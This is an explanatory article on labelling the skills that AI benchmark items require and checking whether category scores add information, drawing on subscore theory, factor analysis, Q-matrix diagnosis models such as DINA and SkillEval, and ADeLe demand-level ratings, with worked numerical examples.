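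Labelling the steps of a solution shows where each skill is needed. For example, answering "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" takes four steps: finding out what kind of battery the car uses, what that battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave gets that hot. The first three steps require facts, and the last also requires comparing numbers. If a designer records a model's answer to each step, they can easily tell a wrong melting point from a wrong comparison.

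This works only if different people would break a question down the same way. Geva and colleagues had two workers break down each of 50 questions, and for 44 of them the two breakdowns followed the same reasoning path. That is encouraging, but workers on this task normally saw the facts that the question's writer had in mind, which probably made their steps more alike. The skill labels came from a discussion, so there are no independent votes from which to calculate agreement.

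GIM, the benchmark of 820 problems designed to mix skills, combines both kinds of scheme. Each problem has one primary category and any number of secondary ones, drawn from seven broad categories with 18 subcategories. Patel and colleagues had a language model assign the categories and reviewed a sample, but did not have annotators vote. The average problem has 2.83 categories, so keeping only the primary one would discard about 65% of the assignments.

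One problem in the public set gives a man's distance from the sea, which shrinks by one every hour while the tide is rising. The solver has to notice that the tide must turn during the man's 17 hours in the house. The primary label is physical and spatial reasoning, and the secondary labels are word problems, temporal reasoning and general knowledge. A model that subtracted 17 from 18 would fail without making any spatial mistake.

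Primary labels can also make a whole category look easy. Nearly every model scored highest on GIM's "constraints" category, which covers instructions such as a required format or a forbidden word. Patel and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that models have mastered constraints, because a hard problem that combines constraints with a calculation tends to get a quantitative label, which leaves the easier problems under constraints. For example, if models score 80% on 40 problems with constraints alone and 50% on 60 that also need a calculation and are labeled quantitative, the category score is 80%, but the average over all 100 problems with constraints is 62%.

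The people who wrote the problems also gave each one about eight free-text labels. Problems with labels about formatting and constraints are also among the easier ones, so how mixed problems were sorted probably doesn't explain the whole difference. These labels support the ranking by difficulty, but they can't show that following constraints is a separate ability.

GIM's graders judge 528 of the problems on separate criteria, typically six per problem. A designer could attach skills to the criteria instead of the problem. In the tide problem, "recognises that the tide turns" and "counts the hours" would then be scored separately, so a failure on one wouldn't count against the other. This would depend on consistent grading. Five language models that graded the GIM criteria agreed well overall (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but less well on constraints (0.68) than on quantitative reasoning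 (0.87).

### Whether a category score adds to the total

If most items draw on the same few skills, a model's total score may be as informative about its causal reasoning as its score in the causal category. Benchmark designers routinely publish category scores. In the review behind *Measuring what Matters*, 363 of 454 entries reported scores for some subset of the task.

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed the rule from the first section that a subscore has added value only if it predicts an examinee's *true subscore* better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the examinee would get over many equivalent sets of questions in the category.

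The comparison measures how much of the squared error each of the two removes, relative to guessing the group average for everyone. For the subscore, this share equals its *reliability*, the part of the variation in observed subscores that comes from real differences between examinees and not from luck. For the total score, it is:

(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

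The subscore has added value if its reliability is greater than this number. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) also shows how to test whether the difference could be due to chance.

Sinharay and colleagues work through a fifth-grade test with 55 questions on the meaning of words and 18 on comprehension. The two subscores have standard deviations of 6.65 and 2.05 points and a correlation of 0.65. Their reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.59, and the total's is 0.87. For comprehension, the calculation runs as follows:

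1. The variance of the total is 6.65² + 2.05² + 2 × 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05 = 66.15. Multiplying by 0.87 gives the variance of the true total, 57.55.
2. The variance of the true comprehension score is 2.05² × 0.59 = 2.48.
3. Luck in one subscore is unrelated to luck in the other, so the covariance of the two true scores equals that of the observed scores, 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05 = 8.86. The covariance of true comprehension with the true total is therefore 2.48 + 8.86 = 11.34.
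4. The squared correlation between them is 11.34² ÷ (2.48 × 57.55) = 0.90.
5. The total removes 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78 of the squared error.

The comprehension subscore removes only 0.59, so the total score is the better guide to comprehension. The total is also a better guide to vocabulary than the vocabulary score is, by 0.87 to 0.85, even though the vocabulary score is based on 55 questions.

The two skills look more distinct than they are because luck lowers the observed correlation, which is 0.65. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for this and gives 0.65 ÷ √(0.85 × 0.59) = 0.92, so examinees who are truly good at one skill are nearly always good at the other. Using simulations, Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, found that a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below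 about 0.85 to have added value.

Subscores can be an unreliable guide to a person's relative strengths, as an experiment with the teachers' test from the first section shows. Sinharay and colleagues divided its mathematics and science questions into three short forms, each with ten questions in each subject. On one form, 373 people scored low in mathematics and high in science. Only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics on each of the other two forms. People's science scores on the first form also correlated more strongly with their total scores on the second (0.50) than with their science scores on it (0.42).

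A weighted average of the subscore and the total often estimates the true score in a subject better than either does alone. The made-up trainee teacher scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics. Her subscore alone gives an estimated true score of 13.1, her total alone gives 18.3, and the best combination gives 14.4. Across the test's four subjects, the combination removed 79% to 87% of the squared error, compared with 67% to 85% for the subscores alone. But it can't separate skills that the questions don't measure separately, so it would give nearly the same number for counting and vision in the opening example.

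### One general ability or several

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Matteson, 2026) asked a similar question about 29 language models, using their answers to the text-only multiple-choice questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The scores for the eight subjects did not appear to measure distinct abilities. Simulations with the same number of models showed that the method would have detected clearly separate abilities, so the result is some evidence against them. Small differences are still possible, and the models' rankings varied between subjects slightly more than a single ability would predict. The questions also measured the strongest models, which readers most want to compare, least precisely.

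Most of the other evidence comes from *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single quantity accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five well-known benchmarks. The share would be this high if every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.875, since (1 + 4 × 0.875) ÷ 5 = 90%. For people taking varied mental tests, the usual share is 40% to 60%.

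Larger samples of models give lower but still high figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

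A single general ability would produce a large first factor in models' scores, but other things can produce one too, so the factor doesn't establish a common cause. Benchmarks may share skills, as the counting and vision categories do. Krakauer points out that later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything and that developers train their models on overlapping texts. Either fact would make scores rise together even if the abilities behind them were separate.

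Better evidence for separate abilities comes from changes that affect some scores and not others. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred a description with one general factor, closely tied to model size, and a smaller factor for each benchmark. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, and lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning. A single ability could not move in both directions. The IFEval difference was very stable across repeated analyses, but the MuSR difference was much less so.

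The smaller factors are not simply the skills named in the benchmarks' titles. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, flexible models with several factors still fitted well. Many of the 4,000 entries are also variants of the same few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separate models would.

GIM's results support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues ran models with low and high limits on how long they could reason before answering. On an ability scale that adjusts for problem difficulty, the higher limit added 0.81 for problems labelled temporal reasoning and 0.80 for intuitive ones, but only 0.34 for biology and 0.33 for geography. If all these labels measured the same ability, the gains should have been about equal. Because one problem often has several labels, the true difference in gains between reasoning and knowledge may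 be even larger.

Two benchmarks' total scores can also move together even when models' answers to individual items reflect different abilities. Desai and colleagues tested pairs of benchmarks by checking whether separate abilities predicted models' answers to individual items better than one shared ability did. For three pairs, separate abilities did better than the correlation between total scores had suggested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an older analysis of 29 models that found factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated only moderately with the other two, at 0.43 and 0.51.

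Some other evidence of separate abilities is weaker. Krakauer divided the models by release date and found that the first factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The later figure rests on four models, too few to confirm a second factor. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks and found that total scores often hid large differences. That is a good reason to publish category scores, but scores can also be uneven because some subdomains have harder questions.

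Much of the apparent conflict depends on which models the researchers compare. In the invented example below, a benchmark has two categories of 50 items, and models average 70%. Each model has an overall level that affects both categories, plus a separate strength or weakness in each category. These separate strengths and weaknesses have a standard deviation of 4 points. The columns differ only in how much the models' overall levels vary.

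| | Models of all sizes | Leading models only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of overall level | 15 points | 3 points |
| Correlation between true category scores | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Reliability of a category score | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Share of squared error the total removes | 0.89 | 0.30 |

Among models of all sizes, the two categories look like one ability, and the total score predicts ability in each category better than the category score does. Among the leading models, the same categories look distinct and pass Haberman's test, because these models differ little in overall ability. But a reliability of 0.37 means that most of the variation in their category scores is due to chance. With 500 items per category, the reliability would be 0.86 and the total would remove 0.61 of the error, so the category scores would be worth reading. A designer should therefore apply the test to the models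 that readers will compare, even if testing every available model would give a larger sample.

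## Profiles from multi-skill labels and graded demands

When a question needs both counting and vision, a wrong answer doesn't show which skill failed. To address this, educational testers list every skill each question needs, then use a statistical model to infer from a student's answers which skills the student probably has. Some AI researchers now do the same for language models. Others rate how much of each ability a question demands, instead of only recording that it's needed.

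### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

A *Q-matrix* is a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. It has a 1 where the item needs the skill and a 0 elsewhere. The example below covers four items from the ten-item benchmark, and the last column shows how a new model, Model C, answered them.

| Item | Hypothetical | Numerical | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, ice cream ban | 1 | 0 | right |
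| 4, leaking tank | 1 | 1 | wrong |
| 8, price of pens | 0 | 1 | right |
| 9, length of a train trip | 0 | 1 | wrong |

Turning these answers into a profile takes a *cognitive diagnosis model*, which is a rule for how skills produce right and wrong answers. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a solver either has a skill or lacks it, and that solving an item takes every skill in the item's row. Two numbers for each item allow for exceptions. The *slip* is the probability that a solver with all the required skills still gets the item wrong, and the *guess* is the probability that a solver who lacks at least one of them gets it right. So:

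probability of a right answer = 1 − slip, if the solver has every required skill; otherwise, guess

Suppose every item has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. A solver with both skills has a 90% chance of answering the leaking tank question correctly. A solver who can imagine the unsealed tank but can't do the subtraction has a 20% chance, the same as a solver with neither skill.

With two skills there are four possible profiles. For each profile, the table multiplies the probabilities of Model C's four answers:

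| Profile | Item 3 right | Item 4 wrong | Item 8 right | Item 9 wrong | Product | Probability of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 5.0% |
| Hypothetical only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1152 | 70.5% |
| Numerical only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0144 | 8.8% |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0256 | 15.7% |

The last column divides each product by the total, 0.1633, which assumes that the four profiles were equally likely beforehand. Adding the rows that include each skill gives a probability of 76% that Model C has the hypothetical skill and 14% that it has the numerical one. Counting each item under all its labels would have given 50% and 33%. DINA separates the skills more sharply because weak arithmetic already explains the failure on the leaking tank, so the failure provides little evidence about hypothetical reasoning.

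Nobody knows the slip and guess rates in advance, so a program estimates them and the profiles together from many solvers' answers. It uses the same kind of repeated updating as Dawid and Skene's method for annotators.

Like multi-label scores, DINA can't separate two skills if every item needs both, because it then predicts the same answers for a test-taker with only hypothetical reasoning, only numerical reasoning, or neither.

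### What a wrong Q-matrix does

Model C's profile depends heavily on the 1s and 0s. The next table keeps its answers the same and changes one entry at a time:

| Q-matrix | Has hypothetical skill | Has numerical skill |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 76% | 14% |
| Leaking tank marked as hypothetical only | 36% | 36% |
| Ice cream ban marked as also numerical | 46% | 31% |

If the label for the leaking tank problem omits arithmetic, a failure caused by poor arithmetic counts against hypothetical reasoning, and Model C's clearest strength disappears from its profile. Adding an unnecessary skill to a label has the opposite effect, so a right answer about ice cream can count as evidence of arithmetic. More items with the same labeling error don't help. If a designer marks 100 problems like the leaking tank as purely hypothetical, a model that lacks only arithmetic will fail most of them, and DINA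 will estimate a near-zero probability that it can reason hypothetically.

The estimated slips and guesses can reveal some of these errors. Suppose half the models with the hypothetical skill lack arithmetic. If the Q-matrix omits arithmetic from the leaking tank question, it counts all of these models as having the skills they need, but only 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of them will solve it. The estimated slip will then be about 45% instead of 10%. A high slip suggests that a skill is missing from the question's row, and a high guess suggests that the question doesn't need one of the skills listed. Neither is proof, since an ambiguous question can also have a high slip.

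### A hundred skills from a language model

*SkillEval* applies this approach to 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, graduate-level science, instruction following and several kinds of reasoning. Having people write and fill in a Q-matrix of that size would be very expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini list two to four specific skills for each item and name the most important one. They instructed it not to use general labels such as "logical reasoning" or any label that would fit more than 15% of a benchmark.

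This produced 13,276 different skill names. A program grouped names with similar meanings into 100 clusters, and each cluster became a column of the Q-matrix. An item got a 1 in a column if at least one of its listed skills was in that cluster.

The researchers first tried using only each item's most important skill, which left 43 of the 100 clusters with fewer than ten items and ten columns with none. Using all the listed skills filled the empty columns and reduced the number of clusters with fewer than ten items to 36. The improvement was modest because many of the skills listed for an item fell into the same cluster. The final average is only 1.5 skills per item, so at least half the items still have just one.

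The clusters also differ widely in size, and the one called "truthfulness of nested statements" has 1,880 items. Some names fit poorly. One question in the "quadratic formula" cluster asks for the domain of a function with nested square roots, and another asks for the largest value of a fraction, but neither requires the quadratic formula. A developer who saw a low score under that name could easily train the model on the wrong skill.

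Three annotators with engineering degrees checked the assignments by judging whether each question needed the skill assigned to it. A majority accepted 652 of 780 assignments (84%), and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.715. Agreement was far higher than on the ARC reasoning labels, but the task was easier because annotators only had to accept or reject a suggested skill. They also saw revised skill names, which may have been clearer than the originals. Since they could only judge skills on the list, the check doesn't measure how often GPT-4o-mini left out a skill that a question needs.

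The sample included up to ten items from each cluster, so a cluster of ten items counted as much as the one with 1,880. The acceptance rate for the whole Q-matrix could therefore differ noticeably from the sample's. Some skills also have little data. The 64 larger clusters supplied 640 of the 780 assignments, so the 36 smaller ones must have supplied the other 140, or about four items each.

The labels also depend on what the labeller sees, as they did when people labelled the giant redwoods question. For 2,470 mathematics and science items, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini list the skills once from the question alone and once from the question with its solution. The two lists shared 37% of their words on average, while two lists made from the question alone shared 73%. A second language model compared the lists and chose neither kind more often overall. Among its consistent choices, it chose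 the question-only lists more often in mathematics (59%) and the lists made with the solution more often in science (61%). The researchers kept the question-only lists, partly because many benchmarks have no written solutions.

### A diagnosis model that learns how skills combine

DINA's all-or-nothing skills suit language models poorly. A model that reads pictures correctly 60% of the time neither has the skill nor lacks it. *SkillEval* uses a neural diagnosis model instead, which gives each language model a mastery between 0 and 1 on every skill. Each item has a difficulty on each skill, also between 0 and 1, and a *discrimination*, which controls how strongly the gap between mastery and difficulty affects the prediction. The calculation has three steps:

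1. Subtract the item's difficulty from the model's mastery, skill by skill, and multiply by the item's discrimination.
2. Multiply each result by the Q-matrix entry, so that skills the item doesn't need become 0.
3. Feed the results into a small neural network that outputs the probability of a right answer.

For example, a model might have a mastery of 0.9 in counting and 0.5 in vision, and an item might have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7 in those skills. The differences are +0.3 and −0.2 before they are multiplied by the item's discrimination, and the network has learned from other answers how much the shortfall in vision matters. The researchers constrained the network so that higher mastery never lowers the predicted probability of a correct answer. A second component estimates an item's difficulties and discrimination from its text, so the method can make predictions about items that no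 model has answered.

The network doesn't have to assume that an item needs every skill in its row. Two items show the difference:

| Item and skills | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-trading puzzle: tracking events, tracking trades | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing task: word-count limits, adapting Urdu dialogue | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The percentages are the shares of models in each group that solved the item. The puzzle results roughly match DINA's predictions, although under DINA the last three groups would have the same chance of solving it. On the writing task, models with only the first skill did no worse than models with both, while those with only the second failed more than half the time. The researchers say either skill is enough for this task, but the results fit at least as well with the explanation that it mainly needs control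 of word count and that the Urdu skill doesn't belong in its row.

### How far the profiles can be trusted

Retraining the diagnosis model hardly changes the profiles. Across five training runs with different random starting points, the estimates for a skill correlated at 0.96 on average. IRTNet, a rival method that describes each model with hundreds of unnamed dimensions, had a correlation of about 0, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated its dimensions to match as well as possible. However, all five runs used the same Q-matrix, so the result shows only that the calculation is stable. The experiment with solutions suggests that a new round of labelling could change the profiles much more.

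The researchers compared predictions using the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. On unseen items, *SkillEval* had an AUC of 72.15%, while IRTNet had about 75%. IRTNet predicts individual answers somewhat better because it can use all its dimensions for every item, but nobody can say what those dimensions mean.

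An AUC of 72% is a poor measure of how much the profiles contribute. In another test, the researchers gave 200 new models the same average profile and predicted which items each would solve, with an AUC of 68.2%. Profiles based on each model's own answers to 7,618 items raised it only to 69.3%. Most of the predictive power came from knowing which items are hard for models in general.

The researchers also predicted each model's overall score on the unseen items. These predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.989 for *SkillEval* and 0.993 for IRTNet. But 61% of those items came from one benchmark, BBH, which both methods predicted well, so the pooled score mostly reflected BBH. On the mathematics benchmark alone, the correlations were 0.977 for *SkillEval* and 0.852 for IRTNet, and on instruction following they were 0.966 and 0.718. The pooled correlations hid this clear advantage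 for the named skills. A micro-average has the same problem when one category dominates a benchmark.

A harder test is whether a skill's estimated mastery predicts a model's results on that skill beyond what simpler scores already predict. The researchers measured this with a partial correlation, which removes the effect of the simpler scores:

| What the researchers held constant | Remaining correlation |
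|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 |

Even the first figure is less impressive than it looks, because randomly reassigning the skills within each benchmark still gave 0.22. The last figure is close to zero, so someone who already knew a model's accuracy on the 38 subtasks, such as the different types of BBH puzzle, would learn almost nothing more from its skill profile. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini was given the benchmark and subtask names when it listed the skills, so some skills may be little more than new names for subtasks.

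The profiles also don't extend well to new kinds of items. When the researchers left two benchmarks out of training, the AUC on those benchmarks was 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Fifteen skills then had no training items, but that explains only part of the failure, since most of the instruction-following items involved skills the model had been trained on.

Sending each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success gave 65.7% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest single model. A variant that picked the model needing the least computation among those likely to succeed matched the strongest model with a quarter of the computation. In 81 pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions differed significantly from its base version on 14 skills. Most of the gains were in following instructions, as one would expect from that training.

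### Rating how much an item demands

A Q-matrix marks a simple subtraction and an olympiad problem with the same 1 for arithmetic. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, replace these binary entries with *demand levels* from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Their dataset, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with each item rated on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge.

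The remaining two scales measure things that make an item harder without requiring a particular skill. *Atypicality* is how unlikely a model is to have seen something similar in training, and *volume* is how long the item would take a competent person. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take more mathematical ability. A separate percentage, *unguessability*, is lower for multiple-choice questions.

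Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example items for each level. Zhou and colleagues say that a logic puzzle about which groups overlap might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. They tried to make the levels comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 should be able to solve an item at level 3, and one in 1,000 an item at level 4.

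Zhou and colleagues didn't calibrate the levels by testing people, and one of their examples breaks the rule. In this well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The researchers suggest that working out where Sally will look might be at level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children can do it by the age of five. A 4 on one scale may therefore mean something very different from a 4 on another.

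GPT-4o made all 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They met to discuss items where their ratings were two or more levels apart, and settled the rest by majority vote. Agreement between the final human ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. Agreement among the human raters before the meeting averaged 0.83.

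These figures are values of rWG, not kappa. rWG compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if people picked levels at random. It is a lenient measure, since by the usual formula two raters who are always exactly one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83. An average of 0.86 therefore shows that GPT-4o was usually close to the human consensus, but GPT-4o could still have been one level off on most items. The human raters were members of the team, so outsiders working only from the rubrics might agree less.

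### From demand levels to an ability

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale. At each level, they leave out any item that has a higher level on another scale, because that other demand could easily be the cause of a failure. They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that solves 70% of the items at level 3 and 45% at level 4 has an ability of about 3.8.

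Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on 3,785 items, and got 62% of them right. Adding many more items at level 5 could lower its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change. A model's ability also depends only on its own answers, while its mastery in a diagnosis model can change when researchers add other models to the data.

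Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is two levels too low. A real example is a small DeepSeek reasoning model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative and 4.3 in logical reasoning, which was tested on two benchmarks that supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where the typical demands are 2 and 1, but 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demands of 4 or 5.

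The ratings can also be used to check benchmark labels. Zhou and colleagues say that a benchmark measures an ability well if its items cover a wide range of levels on the scale for that ability and place low demands on unrelated abilities. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Three tests of reasoning about time, for instance, varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. The cut-offs (an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) are arbitrary, but the mismatch is too widespread to depend on them entirely.

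Ability estimates at the top of the scales are unreliable. ADeLe has few items at level 5, and the best of the 15 models tested solved many of them. Their estimated abilities could be above 5, and such estimates required extending the curve beyond the data. All 15 models are now outdated, and profiling the models of late 2026 would require harder items and additional levels.

### What predicts success

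Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of the 15 models to predict, from the ratings alone, which items that model would solve. The average AUC was 84% on items from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. It also needed about 300 hours of computing per model, compared with four seconds for the ratings-based program.

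In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeat the test with smaller sets of ratings and other ways of classifying items. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts questions into levels from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Miller and Tang's scheme has six kinds of task, such as summarising and finding information. For the single difficulty rating, GPT-4o rated each question from 1 to 5.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
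|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 83.8% | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| Six most informative ratings | 81.1% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Abilities and knowledge only | 82.7% | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 74.2% | 70.1% | 64.4% |
| Single difficulty rating | 72.9% | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 65.9% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Miller and Tang | 65.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% |

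(The supplement appears to swap the captions for new tasks and new benchmarks in the last three rows. The order here matches the article.)

The 18 scales clearly predict better than both of the other taxonomies, and the abilities and knowledge areas predict well without the three extra ratings. On new benchmarks, however, a single difficulty rating achieves about 80% of the full set's improvement over guessing. Most of what the detailed ratings add there comes from six of them, although Zhou and colleagues chose those six after seeing which ratings worked best.

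These programs use the demand levels but not the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles more directly by predicting success from the difference between a model's ability and an item's demand on each scale, without training anything. The best version had an AUC of 76%, which is respectable for such a simple formula. This result is a better guide than the programs' results to how much a reader can infer by comparing the two profiles.

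### Comparison with voted categories

| | Voted categories | Q-matrix with a diagnosis model | Demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | One choice per item, from several people | A yes or no for every skill | A level on every scale |
| Other data needed | None | Answers from many models | Items at many levels |
| What a score means | Share of items right | Estimated mastery of a skill | Level at which the model succeeds half the time |
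| If a skill has few items | The score is visibly imprecise | The model fills in from related skills | The curve rests on few points |

People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 ADeLe items on one scale. At that pace, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate every item on all 18 scales. Three people voting on a single label for each item would need about 500 to 1,000 hours in total. Language models make the longer task practical, but someone still has to write the rubrics and check a sample. A diagnosis model also needs a large set of answers. *SkillEval* could use 36 million existing answers, while the designer of a new benchmark may have results from only a dozen models.

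Category scores are the easiest to interpret, since anyone can check them by counting the right answers, but they are misleading when items need several skills. An ADeLe ability also has a plain meaning to a reader who knows the rubric. A mastery score of 0.7 from the neural model has no fixed meaning, because the chance of success also depends on item difficulty.

Too little data is easiest to overlook in a diagnosis model. A category with four items has an obviously wide confidence interval, but a skill with four items gets a mastery estimate that looks as exact as any other. When *SkillEval* profiled new models from 20 well-chosen answers each, it predicted their benchmark scores with an average error of 6.1 percentage points, as good as with 100 answers chosen at random. The skill profiles needed many more answers to stabilize, so a good estimate of a model's benchmark scores can accompany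 a poor estimate of its individual skills. Even after 100 well-chosen answers, the profiles had an average correlation of only 0.53 with those based on all 7,618.

All three methods depend on the labeller. Votes at least record disagreement, while a single list from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show which items are uncertain. Trying another labeller is a useful check. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, the AUC on familiar tasks barely changed (83.5%), but it fell to 80.3% with a much smaller Llama model. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models even when DeepSeek-V3 rated the items, which suggests that its predictability wasn't due to rating the items itself.

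For a benchmark of a few hundred items, the best approach is probably to have several people vote yes or no on each skill for each item, and to publish the resulting Q-matrix with the votes. Follette and colleagues did much the same when 15 experts marked the skills in their numeracy test. The designer can then report accuracy for each common combination of skills. A diagnosis model is worth adding once many models have answered the items and most skills have at least about a dozen items, including some that need no other skill. Demand levels are more useful for comparing benchmarks or predicting results on new ones.

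### Named skills and real causes

People still choose the skills in both methods. In *SkillEval*, a language model proposed the names, but the researchers wrote the rules for acceptable names and settled on 100 clusters. They couldn't have chosen that number by predictive performance, because the AUC was between 71.6% and 72.1% for every number they tried from 50 to 500. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier set of 14 abilities, selecting scales that are general, understandable and conceptually distinct, and they expect to add more. A skill missing from the list can't appear in any profile, and when a model fails a question because it lacks that skill, the failure will count against the listed skills.

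Accurate predictions also don't show that the named skills cause success or failure. Zhou and colleagues describe the comparison of demands and abilities as a causal explanation, but demand levels tend to rise together. On their items, the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others, including logical reasoning. If a model fails the items that rate high on both this scale and logical reasoning, either ability could be the weak one, and the predictions would be equally accurate whichever one a researcher blamed.

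Ablation tests and matched items give better evidence. A designer who suspects that arithmetic affects results on the leaking tank problem could change the 30 litres to 31.7 and the leak from 2 litres an hour to 2.35. The solver still has to imagine that nobody sealed the leak. If a model solves the original but repeatedly fails versions with harder numbers, the arithmetic is the likely cause.
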